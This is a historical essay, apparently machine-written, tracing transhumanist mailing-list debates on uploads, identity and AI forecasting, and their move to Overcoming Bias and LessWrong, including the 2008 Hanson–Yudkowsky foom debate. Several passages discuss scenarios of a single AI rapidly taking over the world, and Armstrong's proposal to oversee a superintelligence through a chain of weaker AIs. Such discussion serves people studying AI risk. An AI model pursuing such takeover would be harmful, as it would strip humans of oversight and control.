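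Voss's and Kurzweil's forecasts were early even by enthusiasts' standards. In 2007 Bruce Klein asked people online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, and about half of his 888 respondents gave a date before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents only as "friends" of an unspecified kind, so the result is weak evidence of expert opinion.

People at the summit also discussed whether anybody should build such machines. James Hughes, another transhumanist, suggested treating AI like nuclear weapons and letting only governments own it. Bailey objected that governments can be dangerous too, and that nobody could stop people from eventually building AI in secret. He concluded that everyone should support the Singularity Institute's attempt to build a friendly AI first.

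The summits were announced on SL4, the mailing list Yudkowsky had started in 2000. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, advertised tickets at $50, and Klein (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, said that Kurzweil would update his predictions in San Jose that October.

### Whether a copy is the same person

Uploading, unlike AGI, raises the question of whether the person survives the process. Members of the old list argued about this so often that in June 2001 one of them called another round of it "the undead thread that keeps coming back". The month before, Leitl had declared the topic dead and said he had wanted to deal with it by pressing the delete key.

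Harvey Newstrom preferred to replace the brain a piece at a time, which another member, Emlyn, had compared to a family axe whose head and handle are replaced again and again. Newstrom said he would have no doubt the result was him, because there would only ever be one person and nobody would die in the procedure. Bullsmith (2002) likewise accepted gradual changes that kept a person's continuity, but held that uploading isn't immortality or even life extension.

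One member tried to show that this view leads to a contradiction. In his example, A will have two copies made, B and C. On Monday A says that B and C will each be him. On Tuesday B says he is the same person as A. If "is" has its ordinary meaning, B and C must then be the same person, which people on Newstrom's side denied. They replied that B and C each *continue* A without being each other, as two branches can grow from one trunk. The member granted that this was consistent, but rejected continuity as the test of identity. He thought a person was a particular state, and that anything in that state was the person.

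More neuroscience would not have settled this, since the two sides could agree on every physical fact about A, B and C and still disagree. The answer matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to upload, but much less to everyone else, because an upload could take a job whether or not it was the same person as the original.

### Whether uploads would come first

*Extropy*, the Extropians' magazine, had published an article on that possibility. In *IF UPLOADS COME FIRST*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to model small units of the brain, and so to upload themselves, before they learned to make human-level AI. Because copying an upload would be fast and cheap, the number of workers would rise quickly and wages would fall. Evolution would again shape human values, favoring uploads that wanted to live and make copies even if their lives were hard or short. Yet total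 wealth should rise, so Hanson thought everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them.

In June 1999 Yudkowsky thought that uploading one person would take a Manhattan Project and, at then-current rates of progress, would happen in about 2040. He expected the singularity to be easy after that, because one could speed up the upload. In June 2002 a list member argued in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* that uploads were very unlikely to come before AI. The member thought that by the time there was enough computing power to upload millions of people, somebody would surely have built an AI with the computers "lying around in the basement".

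This argument is strong if hardware is what holds AI back, but weaker if the obstacle is understanding, because an upload copies a mind that already works. Anders Sandberg said in a talk at TransVision in July 2007 that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it functions as a whole, although they would need to understand its low-level parts. *Anders Sandberg wants to emulate your brain* (Dvorsky, 2007) reports the talk. Sandberg said researchers would probably preserve a brain, slice it, scan the slices, work out the connections and run the resulting model, perhaps with a simulated body and surroundings.

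Sandberg predicted success between 2020 and 2060. The largest simulation he cited had 22 million neurons, about one four-thousandth of the number in a human brain, and covered one second. Scanning was much further behind. He wanted to resolve blocks of tissue 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers, while the best MRI scans resolved about 7.7 micrometers. A cube that wide holds about 365 million such blocks.

He also thought that emulations would emerge gradually if computing power was the last advance to arrive, but rapidly if scanning was, presumably because the computers to run them would already exist. Hanson's sharp transition is therefore more likely if scanning comes last.

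Hanson was still using uploads to think about AI in November 2007, when he asked for the best evidence that AI would come fast. In *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, he started from a rough estimate of when brain emulation would arrive and asked whether AGI would come sooner or later. Yudkowsky, who had once given the list a predicted year, replied that comparing the two meant giving up "any pretense of futuristic prophecy". Both men were writing for Overcoming Bias by then, but this exchange was on SL4.

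By late 2026 Yudkowsky's whole range of dates had passed without a singularity, but AI is now so far ahead of brain emulation that uploads seem very unlikely to come first. In a post to extropy-chat, *When will the singularity happen?*, Clark (2025) quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI and others, and wrote that if they were right, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, which Clark gave as 2039, was "still way too conservative".

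## The AI debate on Overcoming Bias and the posters who went there

Hanson's main argument in the AI debate of 2008 came from economic history, and he had been trying versions of it on the Extropians for ten years. On 17 September 1998, just after giving up on the wider discussion of Vinge's forecast, he turned to Yudkowsky, who seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend "explosive growth". He asked which other kinds of growth Yudkowsky would accept as analogies, and suggested examples such as biological evolution, the growth of cities and progress in AI research. If none was relevant, he wanted Yudkowsky to state the theory concisely and say what evidence could support it.

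### The growth argument on the list

Hanson had drafted a theory of his own that same month. In March 2000 he posted a summary of the revised version and said he now basically predicted a singularity within a century (Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*). He answered one reader's technical questions about the charts and offered to send anyone the spreadsheet. That September he announced a talk that combined the history with a model of how cheap robots could cause such a change (Hanson (2000), in *The Next Really Big Enourmous Thing*).

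The argument reached extropy-chat in October 2004, when Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, forwarded an essay he had seen on the World Transhumanist Association's list. Hanson's idea was that history consists of a few long periods of steady doubling, and that each period's doubling time is far shorter than the last one's. He gave these figures:

| What grew | Doubling time | Times faster than the row above | Doublings |
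|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between galaxies | 10 billion years | | Barely 1 |
| Largest animal brains | About 33 million years | 300 | 16 |
| Number of human hunters | 225,000 years | 150 | 9 |
| Human population under farming | 900 years | 250 | 7.5 |
| World output under industry | 15 years, approaching 6 | 60, approaching 150 | Just over 9 |

If the next period resembles these, it should begin within about seven more doublings of the industrial economy, or roughly 70 years. Its doubling time follows from dividing six years by 300 and by 150:

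$$\frac{6 \text{ years}}{300} \approx 7 \text{ days} \qquad \frac{6 \text{ years}}{150} \approx 15 \text{ days}$$

The pattern is less consistent than it looks, because the rows measure different things (distance, brain mass, population and wealth) and industry fits only with the six-year doubling time that Hanson's model predicted for the future. With the 15-year doubling time that economists had observed, industry grew 60 times faster than farming, well below his range of 150 to 300.

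Hanson also wanted at least a sketch of how an economy could double every week or two. About 70% of world income pays for human labor, while so little is spent on land or energy that making either cheaper wouldn't be enough. So far machines had mostly made workers more productive, and the slow growth of the human population had limited the economy. Machines that could do almost everything people do would remove that limit, since factories could build as many as needed. Hanson thought writing the software for this might take centuries, but that uploads would probably arrive within about 50 years. He imagined the world economy growing 6% in 2040, 14% in 2043 and 500% in 2046. Wages would fall quickly, and people with no other income could starve.

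Finney found an inconsistency between the new essay and *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998). In the earlier paper, Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, so no single new technology was likely to bring on very fast growth quickly. Finney asked how he reconciled the two. The new essay contains part of the answer, since computers had mostly helped workers and the new machines would replace them. But factories, laws and habits would still need time to adjust, and Hanson says little about that in the essay. No reply from Hanson or anybody else on extropy-chat has turned up.

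Blogs were already discussing the essay by then. Saint-Andre (2004) followed a link to it from Tyler Cowen and responded on his own site, in *Phase Shifts*, the day after Finney's message.

### The growth argument on the blog

In June 2008 Hanson used the same history on Overcoming Bias to answer a question he hadn't addressed in the essay, whether one AI could take over the world. His post, *Outside View of Singularity*, starts from a distinction by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo between an inside view, based on the details of the case at hand, and an outside view, based on what happened in similar cases. Hanson thought people relied too much on inside views and forgot how quickly errors accumulate in a chain of details.

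He counted four earlier transitions (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and now put the next doubling time at a week to a month. He also argued that whoever started each transition gained less of an advantage than the pioneers of the one before, and he suggested three reasons:

- A pioneer's lead may last a fixed share of a doubling time, and a doubling time now contains fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else.
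- People have become better at sharing information, so others can copy a new idea before its owners displace them.
- Economies depend on one another more. Britain began the industrial revolution but gained little compared with the rest of Western Europe, because the region industrialized together.

He concluded that the next transition would bring moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

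Hanson admitted that the point about generations depends on how long a generation is. The point could easily reverse for software, which takes minutes to copy. Commenters challenged the other two points. One said that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. Another said that an AI in a basement might not need to share information or depend on anyone. These are good objections, because Hanson's trends come from farmers and manufacturers who had to trade and whose neighbors could see what they were doing.

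Hanson answered several people in the comments and kept bringing them back to one question, the odds that a small group could use AI to take over the world or destroy humanity. When a commenter called Tim said that farming and industry were the wrong comparison, Hanson told him to add the cases he preferred rather than discard the others. This was the kind of focus Hanson had wanted in 1998. The blog was not the only reason for it, since he had also answered readers on the old list when he posted the argument himself, whereas in 2004 Finney posted it for him.

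A version of the argument also appeared that month in the magazine IEEE Spectrum as *Economics Of The Singularity*. On the blog, Hanson compared a sentence in the article with the more modest version in his last draft. He had written that the coming change "may" be as dramatic as the farming and industrial revolutions, but in the published article he "expects" it to be more dramatic.

Yudkowsky responded to the outside view with a parable, in which Plato argues from the likeness between death and sleep that our souls live on in Hades. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky wasn't speaking plainly. Yudkowsky put the objection more directly in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, a later post on LessWrong. Someone there had classed the singularity with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had classed it with past jumps in growth and got a very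 different forecast. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". It is the best objection to Hanson's method, because the history doesn't show which class to use. Hanson replied in a comment on the post that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's abstractions are.

### The foom debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog through November and December 2008 about "foom", a very fast rise in an AI's ability as it improves itself. They republished their posts as a book in 2013. Dai and Crowley call the debate "long-awaited" in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

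Hanson began on 12 November with "Fund UberTool?", a post about an imaginary company. Companies use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes the tools in a set all help improve one another. UberTool Corp believes it has found an exceptionally good set of this kind. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

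Hanson compared a self-improving AI in a basement to a business plan for tools that improve one another, which few investors would fund. Bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly. He thought at most three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy, and even those had spread well beyond the people who started them. He also thought, as he had in 1998, that progress in AI would come from many small insights, which no single team was likely to have all to itself.

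Yudkowsky answered that toolmakers improve their tools but still think with much the same brains, while an AI that rewrites its own code improves the thing that does the improving. A simple equation shows why this could matter. Let $y$ be an AI's ability and let $c$ and $a$ be constants:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = c\,y^{a}$$

If $a$ is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, as the economy does. Each doubling takes longer than the last if $a$ is less than 1, and less time if $a$ is more than 1. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate sharply ("foom"), because a steady rate would require returns to diminish at just the right speed. Hanson could cite long periods of steady doubling, but people with nearly unchanging brains did most of that work, so it is weak evidence about $a$ for a machine that redesigns itself. Yudkowsky had no measurements of $a$ for such a machine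 either.

Early in the debate, Hanson wrote that he thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. They still differed on this at the end. On 10 December Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as an AI that grows in about a week from being unimportant to being able to take over the world. He guessed that this meant about 60 doublings of its ability, or one every three hours. At the fastest rate in his own forecast, which was for the whole world economy, 60 doublings would take over a year.

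Both men expected change far faster than any in recorded history. They disagreed about whether it would happen inside one project or across the whole economy, and therefore about how much depends on the goals of the first AI able to cause it. If one project can get that far ahead, it may have to get its AI's goals right the first time.

The blog was good for this kind of argument because Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for it, so each could give a full post to one part of the question and answer what the other had written a day or two before. They didn't reach agreement, and they debated the subject again in person in June 2011. Hanson wrote another post about it in 2014.

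### Who moved

Hanson made the biggest change, from posting his papers to the old list to running his own blog. But he and Yudkowsky were both still using the SL4 mailing list in November 2007, a year after the blog opened, so neither had given up email for the blog.

Finney, who was still sharing essays on extropy-chat in 2004, became one of the blog's main early authors. Bostrom was using SL4 before the blog existed. In October 2004 he offered its members an essay on how evolution could lead to a bad future, and Wilson (2004) thanked him for it in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*. McCluskey posted too little on extropy-chat for us to say that he moved from it to the blog.

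The early contributor list in Timelines Wiki includes several more people from the mailing lists. They include Chris Hibbert, who had defended Yudkowsky's right to a personal forecast in 2001, and Lee Corbin, who was arguing about emotion and intelligence on extropy-chat in June 2007. Corbin is the best example of someone connected with both extropy-chat and Overcoming Bias at the same time, although being listed doesn't prove that he wrote much for the blog.

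Perry Metzger, an early member of the Extropians' list, tried the blog and gave it up. He explained why on 26 August 2007 in a comment at Econlib (2007), under a post about the value of overcoming bias. He liked Hanson but thought that most of the blog's ideas failed under scrutiny and that it was really about "replacing your biases with biases I (Robin) prefer". He gave an example from physics, where new measurements of fundamental constants often fall outside the error bars of the previous best measurement. Metzger had argued on the blog that physicists may have no way of finding the hidden errors responsible. According to Metzger, Hanson insisted that the physicists were being dishonest with themselves but couldn't tell them what to do differently.

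Metzger's complaint had nothing to do with AI. Hanson replied the next day that if Metzger saw a consistent pattern of error bars that were too narrow, "my advice is to widen them." Physicists can do this without knowing where the errors are, but it doesn't help them find the errors, which was the part Metzger cared about.

### Who stayed

Wallace, Papaioannou, Herrlich and Clark were debating AI on extropy-chat in mid-2007, when Overcoming Bias was more than six months old. That December, a subscriber to the list who signed himself Terry attributed consciousness to quantum interactions between neurons in *Qualia/Consciousness re:subjective and objective*.

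Some of the same people were still discussing AI almost two decades later. In March 2026 Adrian Tymes, who had posted to both the old list and extropy-chat, wrote in a comment on *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* that recent discussions felt different because some of the predictions had begun to come true. Members used to talk about self-improving AI as a hypothetical, and now they had public examples that at least technically qualified. The next month Clark (2026), in *Human extinction outlook*, posted about the singularity to extropy-chat and two other lists at once. When a member of one of those lists said the singularity was at least a decade away, Clark answered that AIs were already building their successors.

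The archive gives a rough idea of the traffic. The software numbers extropy-chat messages as they arrive, so two dated messages show about how many came between them. With the totals for both archives, that gives these averages:

| Period | Messages | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Old Extropians list, about eight years | 130,000 | 1,350 |
| Extropy-chat, October 2003 to October 2004 | 9,600 | 800 |
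| October 2004 to December 2007 | 29,700 | 780 |
| December 2007 to March 2026 | 87,000 | 400 |

If the numbering has no large gaps, the list had lost about 40% of its traffic two years before Overcoming Bias opened. Average traffic then barely changed through the end of 2007, despite the closing of the Institute and the first year of the blog, though the average could hide a drop late in that period. After 2007 the average was half as high, but that period is long and people had many other places to talk online, so the blog can't account for the whole drop. The counts also cover every subject, so debate about AI could have moved elsewhere without changing the total much.

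### SL4, the AGI list and LessWrong

Much of the AI discussion had left the Extropians' list years before Overcoming Bias began. Yudkowsky started SL4 in February 2000 for ideas he thought most people weren't ready to discuss. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how startling a future technology is. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by someone who followed him there from the Extropians, recalls that the big topic was AGI, particularly whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. After a couple of years, SL4 began to die down and its members spent more time in a chat channel. Then Yudkowsky stopped coming, and the channel faded as well. The author remembers a lull before Overcoming Bias, which revived the conversation for people like him.

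People still used SL4 in 2008. In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) asked its members that March to criticize his paper on designing the morals of a superintelligent AI. People had recommended that he post it there. He proposed a chain of progressively less intelligent AIs between the superintelligence and humans, with trustworthiness checked at each step. The top AI would work out the consequences of different moral systems, and people would judge whether those consequences were acceptable. Other readers preferred Overcoming Bias. One recalled in 2011 that he had commented there instead of writing to SL4 because he thought many of the people he wanted to reach wouldn't bother to subscribe to a mailing list.

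People trying to build AGI had their own mailing list, where the AI researcher Ben Goertzel posted regularly. In April 2008 he and another member discussed how general an intelligence can be with limited computing power. The other member argued that the number of situations a machine could face grows exponentially with its sensory inputs, so any useful design needs strong built-in assumptions about the world. Yudkowsky made a related point on Overcoming Bias that August, in his post about smiley faces, but he was worried about the machine's goals, while the builders wanted to get it to work.

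Overcoming Bias was the main home of the debate only briefly. The lesswrong.com domain dates from 10 December 2008, in the last days of the foom debate. A test version of the new site, LessWrong, was running by 26 February 2009, and members could post from early March. Yudkowsky moved his old posts there as its first content, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

LessWrong had features that neither extropy-chat nor Overcoming Bias had offered. Wei Dai, who had run a mailing list since 1998, told its members in March 2010 that he now spent most of his online discussion time at LessWrong (Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*). He liked the voting on posts and comments, the strict standards of clarity and logic, and the threaded comments, which made discussions much easier to follow. Most of this was similar to what one Extropian had wanted in 2001, when he wished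 for something more like Slashdot. People couldn't use LessWrong to argue about AI at first, however, because it opened with a ban on discussing Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute.
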